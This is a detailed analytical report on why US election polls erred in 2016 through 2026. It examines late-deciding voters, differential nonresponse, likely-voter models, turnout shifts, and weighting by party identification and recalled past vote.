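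The error also barely shrank as the election approached. Clinton and colleagues found a signed error of 4.3 points in state polls from the last two weeks and 4.1 points in those from the last week. If voters had been shifting to Trump at the end, the final week's polls should have shown more of that shift.

In 2020 exit polls, about 5% of voters nationally said they had decided in the last week. They favored Trump by 12 points, while earlier deciders favored Biden by 4, so late deciders moved the national margin toward Trump by about 0.8 points. In Wisconsin, late deciders moved the margin toward Trump by 4.3 points in 2016 but by less than 0.2 in 2020, even though polls there missed by 8 points that year. Late deciders in Michigan and Minnesota favored Biden.

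### Undecided voters in 2024

Either undecided voters or nonresponse could explain why the 2024 polls had Kamala Harris's national share about right and Trump's too low. The table gives two possible versions of what voters intended when the final polls were taken. Both assume that 3.2% of voters were undecided and that minor candidates had about 2%.

| | Final polling average | Intentions if late choices caused the error | Intentions if nonresponse caused it | Result |
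|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | 48.0 | 48.0 | 46.7 | 48.3 |
| Trump | 46.8 | 46.8 | 48.2 | 49.8 |
| Minor candidates | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Undecided | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | – |

*Percentages of voters. The split between minor candidates and undecided voters in the polling average is an assumption.*

In the late-choice version, the polls were right and about nine in ten undecided voters then chose Trump. In the nonresponse version, Trump was already ahead and the undecided split evenly, but Trump supporters answered polls at 0.94 times the rate of everyone else. That would have put Harris at 48.1% and Trump at 46.7% in the polls, almost exactly the published average.

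Late deciders could account for all of the 2024 polling error only if they had favored Trump by an extraordinary margin. In Wisconsin in 2016, Trump won about two-thirds of late deciders who chose a major-party candidate. The same split among 3.2% of voters in 2024 would have moved the margin by only 1 point, and the polls missed by 2.7 points. Senate polls had a similar lean, so undecided voters would have had to favor Republicans heavily in those races too.

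Harris's share in the polls looks about right only when the total includes undecided voters. Clinton and colleagues found the same effect in the 2020 state polls, which understated Trump's share by 3.3 points and overstated Biden's by 1.0. When they counted only people who had chosen one of the two, the polls understated Trump's share by 1.4 points and overstated Biden's by 3.1. By the same calculation, the 2024 national average overstated Harris's share by 2.3 points and understated Trump's by only 0.4.

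Calling the same respondents back after the election would help show whether late choices or nonresponse caused the error. If late choices caused it, most of those who had been undecided would report voting for Trump, and the sample's reported vote would match the result. If nonresponse caused it, the undecided would have split about evenly, and the sample would still show Harris ahead by more than a point. A late swing should also make the error smaller in polls taken closer to the election and in polls with fewer undecided respondents. Clinton and colleagues checked the second prediction in 2020 and found that the error was much the same in polls with few undecided respondents.

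## Turnout and likely-voter models

A poll that reaches the right people and records their choices correctly can still get the margin wrong if the pollster misjudges which of them will vote. Turnout may also explain why polls lean toward one party in some years and not in others, since each election brings out a different set of voters.

### How a candidate can change who votes

Some people vote only when a particular candidate appeals to them. An invented example shows how polling error changes if these people also tend to avoid surveys.

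Suppose that 75 of every 100 voters in a presidential election are regular voters, who split evenly, and the other 25 are occasional voters, who favor Trump by 15 to 10. Trump wins by 5 points. Occasional voters of both parties answer polls at half the rate of regular voters, so the poll underrepresents them and has Trump ahead by only 2.9 points, a signed error of +2.1. At the next midterm, all the regular voters return, but only one in five occasional voters does. Republicans win by 1.25 points, and a poll of the people who vote has them ahead by 0.6. The error shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.6 even though neither group's response rate has changed.

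A pollster who noticed the first error could correct the presidential poll exactly by counting each occasional voter twice. But if the pollster kept those weights for the midterm and assumed that all the occasional voters would turn out again, the poll would show a 5-point Republican lead, for a signed error of −3.75.

### Who stayed home in recent midterms

If Trump's candidacy brings occasional Republicans to the polls, the Republican vote should fall sharply whenever he is off the ballot. In *Turnout or persuasion?*, Bronner (2026) calculated the share of its previous presidential vote that each party kept in Senate races at every midterm since 2006. The president's party has always kept between 61% and 70%, while the other party has usually kept between 68% and 81%.

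| Midterm | President's party | Share of previous vote kept by Republicans | Share of previous vote kept by Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Republican | 61–70% | 98% |
| 2022 | Democratic | 68–81% | 61–70% |
| 2026 | Republican | 64% | 92% |

*Senate races. Where the table gives a range, it is the usual one for parties in that position since 2006. Figures from Bronner.*

Republicans lost about a third of their vote in both midterms under Donald Trump, but Democrats lost about as much under Barack Obama and Joe Biden. In 2022, with Trump out of office and off the ballot, Republicans probably kept more of their vote than in 2018 or 2026. The losses therefore follow control of the White House at least as closely as they follow Trump's name on the ballot. Trump may also have a separate effect, but these figures can be explained without one.

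Because ballots are secret, nobody can look up how the people who stayed home would have voted. For 2026, Bronner fitted a statistical model to precinct results in 13 Senate races and estimated that roughly a third of Trump's 2024 voters did not vote. The estimated share who backed the Democrat ranged from 1% in West Virginia to 8% in Texas. Direct Message News' *Who actually stayed home in the midterms* (2026) reports that a post-election survey by the pollster J.L. Partners found similar figures, with 35% of Trump's voters not voting and 8% switching to the Democrats. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have different weaknesses. The survey depends on non-voters responding and admitting that they did not vote, while the model infers individual behavior from precinct totals.

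Official voting records show who voted but not whom they voted for. When Bronner added Georgia's records to the model, the estimated share of the Democratic gain due to people switching sides rose from 38% to about 45%. Estimates for the other states, made without such records, may therefore attribute too much of the gain to turnout.

Voters who had skipped the previous election favored different parties in 2024 and 2026. Pasek and colleagues found that 2024 voters who had not voted in 2020 leaned Republican. For 2026, Political Wire's *Democrats Overwhelmingly Won Voters Who Skipped 2024* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis in which people who had not voted in their state in 2024 favored Democratic House candidates by 30 points, compared with 11 points among people who had. Some of the first group had been too young to vote in 2024 or had since moved from another state.

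If Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, those two margins imply that the newcomers made up roughly 15% of voters and added 3 points to the Democratic lead. A pollster who excluded everyone who didn't vote in 2024 would have understated that lead by 3 points, even with an otherwise perfect sample.

### How likely-voter models work and where they fail

The simplest likely-voter models, such as Marquette's, rely on whether respondents say they will vote. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) of the Pew Research Center warns that people are bad at predicting their own behavior and tend to report what they hope to do. Dimock considers this a bigger problem in midterms and primaries, where turnout is often lower. Exaggeration skews the margin mainly when one party's supporters are more likely than the other's to say they will vote and then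 stay home.

A cut-off screen scores respondents on several answers, typically about past voting, interest in the campaign and intention to vote. The pollster ranks respondents by score and keeps those at the top, often choosing the cut-off so that the share kept matches expected turnout. Someone just above the line counts as a full voter and someone just below it is excluded, although the two may be almost equally likely to vote. The screen also depends on a good estimate of total turnout. In 2026, according to Direct Message News, turnout reached 49% of eligible voters, the second-highest figure for a midterm since 1914. A screen that assumed ordinary midterm turnout would have excluded too many people.

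A third approach gives each respondent a probability of voting, usually estimated from the person's voting history in the voter file and characteristics such as age. A respondent with a 30% chance of voting counts as 0.3 of a voter. This avoids the sharp line of a cut-off screen, but because the probabilities come from earlier elections, they will be wrong if a group starts voting at a different rate. They are little more than guesses for young people, who have hardly any voting history.

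The table gives an invented example of a midterm in which turnout rises among occasional Democrats and nobody else.

| Group | Registered voters | Turnout at last midterm | Turnout this time | Say they are certain to vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular Democrats | 300 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Regular Republicans | 300 | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Occasional Democrats | 200 | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| Occasional Republicans | 200 | 20% | 20% | 40% |

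Democrats win by 310 votes to 280, or 5.1 points. A model that uses turnout at the last midterm as each person's probability of voting predicts 280 votes for each party, missing the margin by 5.1 points. A cut-off screen that keeps the 600 people with the best voting records also shows a tie. Counting everyone who claims to be certain to vote gives the Democrats a lead of 380 to 350, or 4.1 points. This is only a point too low, although 730 people said they were certain to vote and only 590 voted.

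Stated intention works well here because the new voters said they would vote. If the increase had been among occasional Republican voters who expressed no more interest in voting than before, all three models would have shown a tie in an election that Republicans won by 5.1 points. A pollster cannot tell before the election whether a surge in turnout will come from people who say they will vote.

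### Turnout in the 2024 polls

Pasek and colleagues found that turnout shifted in Trump's favor in 2024 and that pollsters did not anticipate the shift. Turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020, particularly rural ones and those on the outer edges of cities, and fell in counties that had leaned toward Biden. Most polls assumed that voters would be distributed across the country much as they had been in 2020.

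Pasek and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the weighted samples of three national polls, which recorded each respondent's county, with the votes cast. The samples overrepresented counties Biden had won and underrepresented counties Trump had won. They conclude that misjudged turnout explains a moderate part of the Democratic lean in 2024 polls. Only a few pollsters had weighted by local area or projected turnout separately for different regions.

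Many polls also included too few people who had not voted in 2020, even when they correctly found that this group leaned Republican. This mattered most in the swing states, where such voters were especially common, but it probably explains only a small part of the national error. If these voters were 15% of the electorate but 10% of a poll, and favored Trump by 10 points more than everyone else did, correcting their share would move the poll's margin by only half a point.

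These comparisons cannot fully separate turnout-model error from nonresponse. A weighted sample may have too few people from Trump's counties because the likely-voter model gave them low probabilities of voting, or because they never answered the survey. It may also have too few people who skipped the previous election for either reason, since they may be both hard to reach and hard to identify as voters.

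In 2024, a pollster's choice of likely-voter model affected accuracy more than most of its other choices. Firms that used voter records, or combined several characteristics in a statistical model, had somewhat smaller errors than firms that relied on respondents' stated likelihood of voting. They also did better than firms that reported results for all registered voters or all adults. Giving each respondent a probability of voting worked better than dividing the sample into voters and non-voters.

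This comparison covers only the 39 firms that answered a questionnaire, out of 86 that received it. Firms with detailed turnout models also tended to weight by party, so the models may not be the reason their polls were more accurate. The same inquiry also found that polls that drew their samples from voter files were occasionally a little less accurate than polls that used online panels or postal addresses. One reason Pasek and colleagues suggest is that pollsters who rely on voter files have more trouble identifying which new or irregular voters will vote.

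### Morris's diagnosis of 2026

Morris considers two explanations for why polls understated Democrats in 2026. Democrats, or people moving towards them, may have been less likely to answer surveys, the reverse of 2016 and 2020. Or pollsters may have reached a representative sample but misjudged who would vote. Morris concludes that turnout explains most of the miss, and that the models relying most heavily on vote history appear to have had the largest errors. In *Why it matters that 2026 wasn't all turnout*, Morris (2026) adds that these models expected too many Republicans to vote and discounted Democrats who said they would, especially young and nonwhite ones.

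The main evidence comes from polls that Morris's newsletter runs with the survey company Verasight. The samples of adults are weighted so that respondents' recalled 2024 vote matches the actual result, a 1.5-point Trump lead in the two-party vote. But respondents who said they would definitely vote in 2026 had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points. The Voter Poll, a large survey of voters, found that people who voted in November 2026 had backed Harris by about 5 points. In the September and October Verasight polls, respondents who said they would definitely vote favored Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, close to the 14-point win that Morris projected from the vote count.

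Morris also checked whether the poll had found the right number of people changing sides.

| Vote in 2024 | Morris's final poll, definite voters | The Voter Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9% Democratic, 89% Republican | 7% Democratic, 91% Republican |
| Harris | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican | 97% Democratic, 2% Republican |
| Did not vote | 70% Democratic, 22% Republican | 71% Democratic, 25% Republican |

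*House vote in 2026. Figures from Morris.*

The poll found slightly more people who had switched from Trump to the Democrats than The Voter Poll did, although the difference is within the margin of error. If these switchers were avoiding surveys, the poll should have found too few of them.

These figures also show that a turnout mistake alone could account for the whole error. If people who voted for Trump or Harris in 2024 voted in 2026 as The Voter Poll found, Democrats win this group by 10 points when Harris voters outnumber Trump voters by 5 points. They win it by only 4.2 when the group has the same balance as the 2024 electorate, with Trump ahead by 1.5. A likely-voter model that assumed the 2024 balance would have understated Democrats by almost 6 points, slightly more than generic-ballot polls did. Any other source of the same excess of Trump voters, such as weighting likely voters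 to match the 2024 result, would have had the same effect.

In Morris's account, stated intention did better than models based on voter records, the reverse of the 2024 ranking. Both findings could be right, because respondents' statements are most useful when new voters are eager to say they will vote. But the firms' other methods may explain the 2024 result more than their turnout models do, so the reversal could be smaller than it looks.

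### What the test cannot rule out

The close match between Morris's definite voters and the electorate depends partly on the poll's weighting. If too few Harris voters had answered, weighting the sample to the 2024 result would have counted those who did more heavily, correcting the shortage before Morris looked at who planned to vote. The test therefore shows that stated intention to vote identified a realistic electorate within a corrected sample, but not that the uncorrected sample was representative or that polls without this correction had reached enough Democrats.

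Morris also acknowledges that matching on 2024 vote would not reveal a shortage of people who had moved from Trump to the Democrats. The comparison of switching rates partly answers this concern, but its benchmark, The Voter Poll, is also a survey. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) describes it as a survey of tens of thousands of voters by the firm SSRS, with a margin of sampling error of 0.6 points. If switchers avoided both surveys, the two could show similar switching rates and still be wrong.

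The benchmark is less certain for people who skipped 2024. Democrats lead among them by 46 points in The Voter Poll but by 30 in the Times analysis. The Times counted anyone who had not cast a ballot in the same state as having skipped the election, including people who had voted elsewhere and then moved. This definition may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make the close agreement between Morris's poll and The Voter Poll less reassuring.

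The evidence also rests largely on one pollster's surveys. In a random sample of 1,500 people, one party's lead over another has a margin of error of about 5 points, so agreement to within a point or so is partly luck. Morris's published final poll had Democrats ahead by 12 points, which was better than the average but still about 2 points short.

Even if Morris's definite voters matched the election result exactly, that would not prove that other firms' models had failed. Marquette's rule of counting people certain to vote moved its margins towards Democrats, and other likely-voter models may have done the same but by too little. A proper test would compare firms that used different models but were otherwise similar. The five firms that Stevenson ranked also differed in how they recruited and weighted respondents, so they do not allow that comparison.

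### Turnout and vote switching

Other analysts have mostly studied why Democrats won, not why polls understated their support. If a Trump voter switches to the Democrats and tells a pollster so, the switch changes the election result without causing any polling error. Turnout causes an error only to the extent that pollsters failed to predict it.

Across the 13 Senate races, Bronner attributes 73% of the Democratic gain since the 2024 presidential election to turnout and 18% to switching. J.L. Partners similarly put turnout's share at about two-thirds. In these calculations, the Republican margin falls by one vote when a Trump voter stays home and by two when a Trump voter backs the Democrat. Bronner points out that staying home can be a partial change of mind, so the split between turnout and persuasion is less clear than the percentages suggest.

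Grossmann (2026), in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing*, similarly says that Harris voters were far more likely to return than Trump voters and that few people changed their minds. Grossmann's guest Will Jordan, an analyst at Global Strategy Group, found that nearly every House district moved towards Democrats compared with the presidential vote. A national shift in either turnout or opinion would produce this pattern, so the pattern can't show which occurred. A shift in turnout would make every pollster who relied on old turnout rates wrong in the same direction.

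Ruy Teixeira thinks vote switching played a larger role. AEI's *The Case of the Missing Trump Voters* (2026) argues that a great many people who supported Trump in 2024 voted for Democrats in 2026. Morris also rejects the idea that turnout alone decided the election. In September 2024, Gallup found that Americans preferred the Republicans by 5 points to handle the problem they considered most important. Two years later, they preferred the Democrats by 11. Gallup surveys all adults, so differences in turnout cannot explain the change.

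The Texas Senate race suggests that turnout may not explain the whole polling error. Bronner's estimates imply that turnout moved the margin by about 16 points in Iowa and 14 in Texas, while vote switching moved it by about 2 points in Iowa and 8 in Texas. If unexpected turnout were the only problem, polls should have missed by similar amounts in the two states. The New York Times and Siena, AtlasIntel and YouGov polled both states. In Stevenson's figures, their final polls missed by an average of 2.3 points in Iowa and 6.4 in Texas, where all three understated the Democrat.

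One possible reason is that polls in Texas found too few people who had switched. Bronner estimates that switching there was much more common in precincts with more Hispanic residents, and pollsters have previously had trouble measuring Hispanic voters' preferences. Dimock writes that fake respondents in online opt-in polls particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. Two states are too few to settle the matter, and Bronner's Texas data cover only part of the state.

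A simple turnout explanation also fits the 2018 midterms poorly. Democrats kept even more of their previous vote that year than in 2026, yet polls had no clear partisan lean. Pollsters may have relied less on vote history in 2018, or another error may have cancelled out the turnout error.

Voting records could provide a better test. After an election, a pollster can look up which respondents voted and recalculate the poll's margin using only those people. If the 2026 polls were wrong because of their likely-voter models, the recalculated margins should be close to the actual result. If Democrats still do worse among these voters than they did in the election, the error comes from the sample, its weighting or the respondents' answers. States had not finished publishing the necessary records when Morris wrote in mid-November.

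## Weighting by party and past vote

After each polling miss of the Trump years, pollsters added variables to their weights. They turned to education after 2016, and then increasingly to party and recalled vote (what respondents say they did at the previous election). Because party and past vote are closely tied to the choice a poll measures, weighting on them can remove more error than demographic weighting, but it can also add more if the targets are wrong.

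### From education to past vote

Most 2016 polls included too many college graduates, who respond to surveys more readily and are more likely to vote Democratic. Weighting by education became far more common after that election, according to Silver Bulletin's *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science* (2025). By 2020 nearly all late state polls used it, yet they overstated Democratic support by more than the 2016 polls had.

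Many pollsters then began to correct the political balance of their samples directly. Almost 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party or past vote, according to the Pew Research Center report *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026). Nate Cohn, who runs the New York Times/Siena poll, told Silver Bulletin that by his count most pollsters were already using recalled vote.

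Kennedy (2026), in *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*, concedes that there are good arguments against political weighting, many of which Pew had made over the years. Pew changed its position because response rates had fallen steeply and the gap in response between the parties had grown. It has weighted its main panel on party since 2014 and added the 2024 presidential vote in June 2025.

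### Where the targets come from

The true totals for the population are easy to find for education and harder to find for politics.

| Weighting variable | Usual source of the target | How the target can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Census Bureau surveys | It describes all adults, and voters are better educated |
| Party identification | Large benchmark surveys | People change party, and the benchmark has errors of its own |
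| Party registration | Voter files | Records go out of date, and some states do not register voters by party |
| Recalled vote | Official result of the last presidential election | People misreport their vote, and a different set of people votes next time |

There is no official count of how many Americans consider themselves Democrats or Republicans. Pew estimates the numbers with an annual survey that people can answer online, on paper or by phone, and that gets a relatively high response rate. Other pollsters use Pew's estimates to weight their own samples. Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, describes using a running three-year average of Pew's figures, alongside Census targets and the 2024 election result. An average over several years is less noisy than a single survey, but it is slower to reflect real changes. If Republican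 identification drops by 3 points in the latest year, the three-year target drops by only 1, and the weighted sample includes too many Republicans.

Past vote has an exact target, the certified result, but matching respondents to it is difficult because a pollster has to know both whether they voted and for whom. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* describes two safeguards that Pew's panel of about 10,000 adults has and most polls lack. Pew asks most panelists how they voted immediately after the election, while they still remember, and checks official records to see whether they voted. Its annual benchmark survey interviews new people each time, so there Pew has to rely on their memories.

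A hypothetical example shows why weighting by past vote can work where weighting by education fails. Suppose the last election was a tie, 95% of each side's voters are sticking with their party, and this election is also tied. Current Trump supporters answer polls at 0.9 times the rate of everyone else, so the raw sample has the Democrat ahead by 5.3 points. Weighting the sample so that half the respondents voted for each party last time cuts the false lead to 1 point. The remaining error comes from people who switched sides, because the poll still reaches too few current Trump supporters among each party's past voters.

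Weighting on past vote helps much less if the Trump supporters missing from a sample did not vote last time, since they have no past vote to match. It also changes little when other weights have already largely corrected the partisan skew. Pew found that weighting on past vote as well as party moved 182 of 184 estimates in two 2025 surveys by 1 point or less. Before the change, those surveys had slightly too many Harris voters.

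### Reweighting the 2024 polls

The best evidence on how much these adjustments matter comes from the individual responses that pollsters shared with Pasek and colleagues. The researchers weighted every raw sample the same way, first by common demographics and then by demographics plus the 2020 vote.

| Weights applied | Average signed error | Standard deviation of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | 7.6 |
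| Demographics | +5.5 | 4.0 |
| Demographics and 2020 vote | +3.4 | 4.1 |

*Points of margin, in samples that came with the polling firm's own weights. Figures from Pasek and colleagues.*

The raw samples leaned heavily towards Democrats. Demographic weights removed about a third of that lean, and weighting by 2020 vote removed another quarter. The last row excludes 11 samples that had no record of respondents' 2020 vote, so the comparison is slightly uneven. Without those 11, the first two figures are +9.9 and +5.1. Weighting by past vote reduced the lean by roughly 2 points whether or not the first two figures include those samples.

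Turnout shifts probably explain part of the remaining 3.4 points, because matching a sample to the 2020 result cannot account for them. These samples also came from firms that volunteered them, and even with the firms' own weights, their errors were larger than those of public polls in general.

Comparisons between published polls show a weaker benefit. Polls that weighted on respondents' stated party had slightly smaller errors in 2024, while those that used party registration sometimes did worse. Results for past vote were inconsistent, and some firms were about as accurate without it. Firms that weight on politics differ from other firms in many ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the weights. Brian Schaffner, a political scientist at Tufts University who manages the Cooperative Election Study, told the Niskanen Center before the 2024 election that the growing use of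 weighting by education, party, past vote and urban or rural location had probably helped pollsters avoid undercounting Trump supporters. That is reasonable if he meant an improvement of a couple of points.

### Why the 2024 polls agreed so closely

Swing-state polls were unusually close together in 2024. Pasek and colleagues found that polls of the same state had a standard deviation of 2.3 points around that state's average, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points on the margin among random samples of 800 people. Some observers suspected "herding", in which pollsters adjust or withhold results that stray from the consensus.

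Weighting on past vote can bring polls equally close together without dishonesty. If one random sample includes too many Democrats and another too few, weighting both to match the last election's result removes most of the difference. Suppose 85% of a state's voters voted in the last election and 95% of them are sticking with their party, while the other 15% are new and evenly split. The chance variation between samples of 800 then falls from 3.5 points to about 2. The pollster Mark Blumenthal told Silver Bulletin that polls weighted on party or past vote will be more consistent by design.

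Pasek and colleagues tested for herding by comparing each poll with other firms' polls from the seven days before its release and the seven days after. If a firm copied its competitors, its polls should be closer to the earlier polls, which it could see, than to the later ones. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier polls.

This test would miss some kinds of herding. When a race is stable, the averages before and after a poll are nearly the same, so a copied result would be close to both. Andrei Roman, who heads AtlasIntel, suggested to Silver Bulletin that pollsters in a tight race might also nudge their results towards a tie, which spares them from naming a winner. Such a poll would also be about equally far from the earlier and later averages.

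The reweighting experiment is stronger evidence. When the researchers applied common weights to the raw samples, with no chance to see anyone else's results, the spread fell by nearly half, to about what the firms' own weights produced. Shared methods were enough to explain the agreement. But most of the reduction came from demographic weights, so the experiment does not show that weighting by past vote in particular made the polls more alike.

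Weighting by past vote removes chance differences between polls, but if the past-vote target is wrong, the polls all share the same error. Their close agreement therefore did not guarantee that they were accurate.

### Misreported votes

The oldest objection to weighting by recalled vote is that people misreport it, usually in favor of the winner. Political Wire (2024) quotes an explanation of how this might have affected polls that year. If some 2020 Trump voters said they had voted for Biden, a sample with the right mix of voters would appear to contain too many Biden voters. The pollster would then reduce the weight of everyone who claimed a Biden vote, including the genuine Biden voters, and the poll would understate Harris's support.

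If just 1% of voters say they backed one candidate when they voted for the other, the recalled margin shifts by 2 points, and weighting the sample to match the actual result shifts the new poll by nearly 2 points in the opposite direction. The 2024 polls were too favorable to Harris, so any such error toward Trump must have been smaller than the errors toward Harris. Misreporting may have made past-vote weighting look better than it was by offsetting part of the shortage of Trump supporters.

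People who misremember their past vote do not always side with the winner. *Total Recall Bias*, an October 2026 study by Nuttycombe and Foley for the research group State Navigate, reviews Dutch, Canadian, French and Norwegian surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly. In those surveys, people's memories drifted towards the party they currently preferred, mostly among the least politically engaged. Norwegians who had switched parties misremembered their earlier vote at several times the rate of consistent partisans.

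By 2026 Trump was the previous winner and an unpopular president, so recalled votes drifted away from him. The Argument's *The Trump voters telling pollsters they never voted for him* found that Trump voters who disliked him were less likely to admit having voted for him, and that people who liked him but had not voted for him were more likely to claim they had. His disapproval rating was then 15 points higher than his approval rating. Early in his second term, when he was more popular, the same tendency would probably have inflated his recalled vote.

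If disillusioned Trump voters stop admitting they voted for him, those who still admit it are more loyal than his 2024 voters as a whole, and weighting by past vote gives these loyalists extra influence. Morris (2026) reported in August that other pollsters were worried about this.

Morris tested for it in October by asking members of the survey company Verasight's panel how they had voted in 2024 and comparing their answers with those they gave when they joined. Raw Story's *Pollster flags Trump voter phenomenon that may be causing polls to underestimate* (2026) reports that most of the 2,028 respondents repeated their original answer. About 6% of Trump voters changed it, and roughly half of those now said they had voted for Harris. Almost all of those who changed their answer to Harris planned to vote Democratic.

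Only 22 people moved from Trump to Harris, and 11 the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time. Morris had earlier estimated from simulations that recall bias cut the Democratic lead on the generic ballot by about 0.8 points. Nuttycombe and Foley put the effect at 1 point using Verasight data alone, and probably 2 points in a standard poll. These estimates agree on the direction but are not independent, since Morris sat on the committee that advised the State Navigate study and all three analyses used Verasight's panel.

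### Cohn's case against recalled vote, and Pew's case for it

Cohn does not weight the Times/Siena polls on recalled vote. He found that doing so would have made polls less accurate in every presidential election since 2004, although it seemed to help in most states in 2024.

Weighting by past vote, a correction meant to make up for missing Trump voters, could have increased the error in some 2020 state polls. In the five state telephone polls that the 2020 task force reweighted, respondents' recalled 2016 votes gave Trump a larger lead than he had actually won, so weighting to the 2016 result would have moved those polls further towards Biden.

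Cohn also objects that the electorate changes between elections. He told Silver Bulletin that in 2024 the method "pretty clearly struggled to account for changes in the makeup of the electorate." A poll might then get the overall margin right but misdescribe the groups that produced it, which makes it much less useful for explaining the election. Pasek and colleagues similarly argue that forcing a sample to match the last electorate can make a poll slow to register real change.

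Pew Research Center acknowledges earlier findings that weighting by past vote could make polls less accurate, but argues that conditions have changed. Before 2016, the party that polls underrepresented varied from election to election, so a fixed correction was as likely to hurt as to help. Polls then underrepresented Trump supporters in three consecutive presidential elections, and weighting works better when the pattern of nonresponse is consistent. Most polls have also moved online, where people may find it easier to admit that they voted for the loser or did not vote, and where panels can record people's votes just after an election and use those answers later. Research in May 2025 found that weighting by past vote improved accuracy or at least did no harm.

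Pew's argument about panels resolves most of the concern that respondents misremember their past vote. Its argument that polling errors follow a steady pattern is weaker for midterms, since polls had no clear partisan lean in 2018 or 2022. Neither argument accounts for a changing electorate, and Pew itself says the benefit of the weighting may not last.

Several pollsters have suggested using past vote less rigidly. Cohn thinks a pollster could weight to the average recalled vote in its previous three polls, which would moderate an outlier without assuming that the last election's result is the right target. Natalie Jackson of the polling firm GQR has proposed weighting only the groups that are skewed in the sample, after seeing samples in which Black voters' recalled vote looked about right and white voters' was too Democratic. Roman would weight on recalled vote only when he expects turnout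 to be about equal on both sides.

### All adults or likely voters

Roman's condition suggests that whether past-vote weighting causes problems in a midterm depends on when the pollster applies it. A pollster can weight a sample of all adults to the last result and then see which of them intend to vote. This assumes only that the people who voted in 2024 are still in the population in roughly the same proportions. If the pollster instead selects the likely voters first and weights them to the last result, the poll assumes that both sides will turn out again at the same rate.

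The difference is large when one side loses interest. Suppose a sample has 2,000 people who voted for Harris or Trump in 2024, with Trump ahead by 1.5 points, as he was nationally. In 2026, 82% of the Harris voters and 72% of the Trump voters turn out. These rates are invented, but they reproduce Harris's 5-point lead among 2026 voters in The Voter Poll. The example also uses that survey's House results, in which Harris voters backed Democrats 97% to 2% and Trump voters backed Republicans 91% to 7%.

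| People who voted for Harris or Trump | Harris voters | Trump voters | 2024 margin | Democratic lead for the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, matched to the 2024 result | 985 | 1,015 | −1.5 | 4.2 |
| Those who vote in 2026 | 808 | 731 | +5.0 | 10.0 |
| The same voters, forced to match 2024 | 758 | 781 | −1.5 | 4.2 |

If the pollster weights the likely voters to match the 2024 vote, each Trump voter counts as 1.07 people and each Harris voter as 0.94. The Democratic lead then falls by almost 6 points, even though every respondent has answered honestly and the pollster has identified exactly who will vote. The result is the same as if everyone who voted in 2024 had voted again. The example leaves out people who didn't vote in 2024, who would raise the lead in the second row further.

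With these loyalty rates, a one-point error in the likely voters' 2024 margin moves the House margin by about 0.9 points. A pollster therefore needs to estimate how the coming electorate voted last time almost as accurately as it hopes to predict the new result. Nuttycombe and Foley say this usually takes guesswork in a non-presidential election, so State Navigate normally weights on party registration or identification instead.

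In Virginia's 2025 election for governor, the average recalled vote in polls that reported one was in line with the state's 2024 result. But according to the exit poll, the people who turned out had backed Harris by 11.7 points, about 6 points more than the state as a whole had in 2024. By the arithmetic above, a gap of that size would make polls about 5 points too Republican, and they missed by about 4. State Navigate's own polls, which were weighted on party identification, had a recalled vote within 0.3 points of the exit poll's and understated the Democrat only slightly.

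After that election, Morris told the economist Paul Krugman in an interview that pollsters who weighted to the 2024 vote had underestimated Democrats more than other pollsters had. Krugman also said in *After the Dem Sweep* that he thought this would affect polls in 2026.

### Did the corrections cause the 2026 miss?

During the 2026 campaign, much of the public worry was that polls might again be missing Republicans. Political Wire's *Are Midterm Polls Underestimating Republicans?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article of October 8 that recalled the misses of 2016, 2020 and 2024. A few analysts warned of the opposite. In a September podcast, *The blue wave is getting bigger*, Morris (2026) gave two structural reasons why polls could be understating Democrats. Rothschild reports that an October analysis in the Post raised the same possibility. If far fewer Trump voters turned out, polls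 that pollsters had matched to the 2024 electorate could show Democrats doing worse than they really were.

Political Wire's *What Might a Polling Miss Look Like?* (2026) quotes two explanations that the election analyst Sean Trende gave in late October for why polls might be overestimating Republicans. Pollsters might have "overcorrected" for earlier misses, removing from their polls a Republican turnout problem that would still exist among real voters. Or they might be giving too much weight to 2024 turnout patterns. These were possibilities rather than a forecast, since Trende could also think of reasons why polls might be underestimating Republicans.

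The warnings were right about the direction of the error, and some described the mechanism well. Morris wrote afterwards that he had not expected to be "quite this right." But the published estimates were too small, since recall bias of 0.8 to 2 points would explain less than half of the 5-point error on the generic ballot.

A rough test is to compare the voters in the polls with the voters who turned out. About half of the polls published in September and October reported how their respondents had voted in 2024. Nuttycombe and Foley found that the recalled vote in these polls, excluding State Navigate's own, averaged 2.2 points more Democratic than the 2024 result. Judging by The Voter Poll, the actual electorate was about 6.5 points more Democratic than that result. The polls' samples were therefore about 4 points too Republican on past vote, which translates into an error of 3 to 4 points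 in the House margin once new voters are included. Morris's average error for 2026 was 3.5 points.

The match is closer than one would expect from such mixed data. The average combines national and state polls, and some of them may have reported recalled vote for all registered voters, which should have been closer to the 2024 result. Still, the match makes it likely that many polls had too many Trump voters among the people they counted as voting.

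It does not show how those voters got into the samples. Some pollsters may have weighted likely voters to match the 2024 vote, while others may have weighted all adults correctly and then used a turnout model that included too many Republicans. Nuttycombe and Foley had also written that a midterm sample under an unpopular Republican president should be a couple of points more Democratic than the last presidential result, and the average poll was almost exactly that. Pollsters seem to have made an ordinary assumption in a year of unusually lopsided turnout, rather than tilted their numbers towards Republicans out of fear.

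The main evidence that past-vote weighting itself was not at fault comes from Morris. He weighted all adults to the 2024 result, yet the definite voters in his sample resembled the real electorate. In a podcast after the election, Morris and Nir defended the method. Morris has a stake in the question because his own polls use it, but his results show that a pollster can weight on past vote without assuming 2024 turnout.

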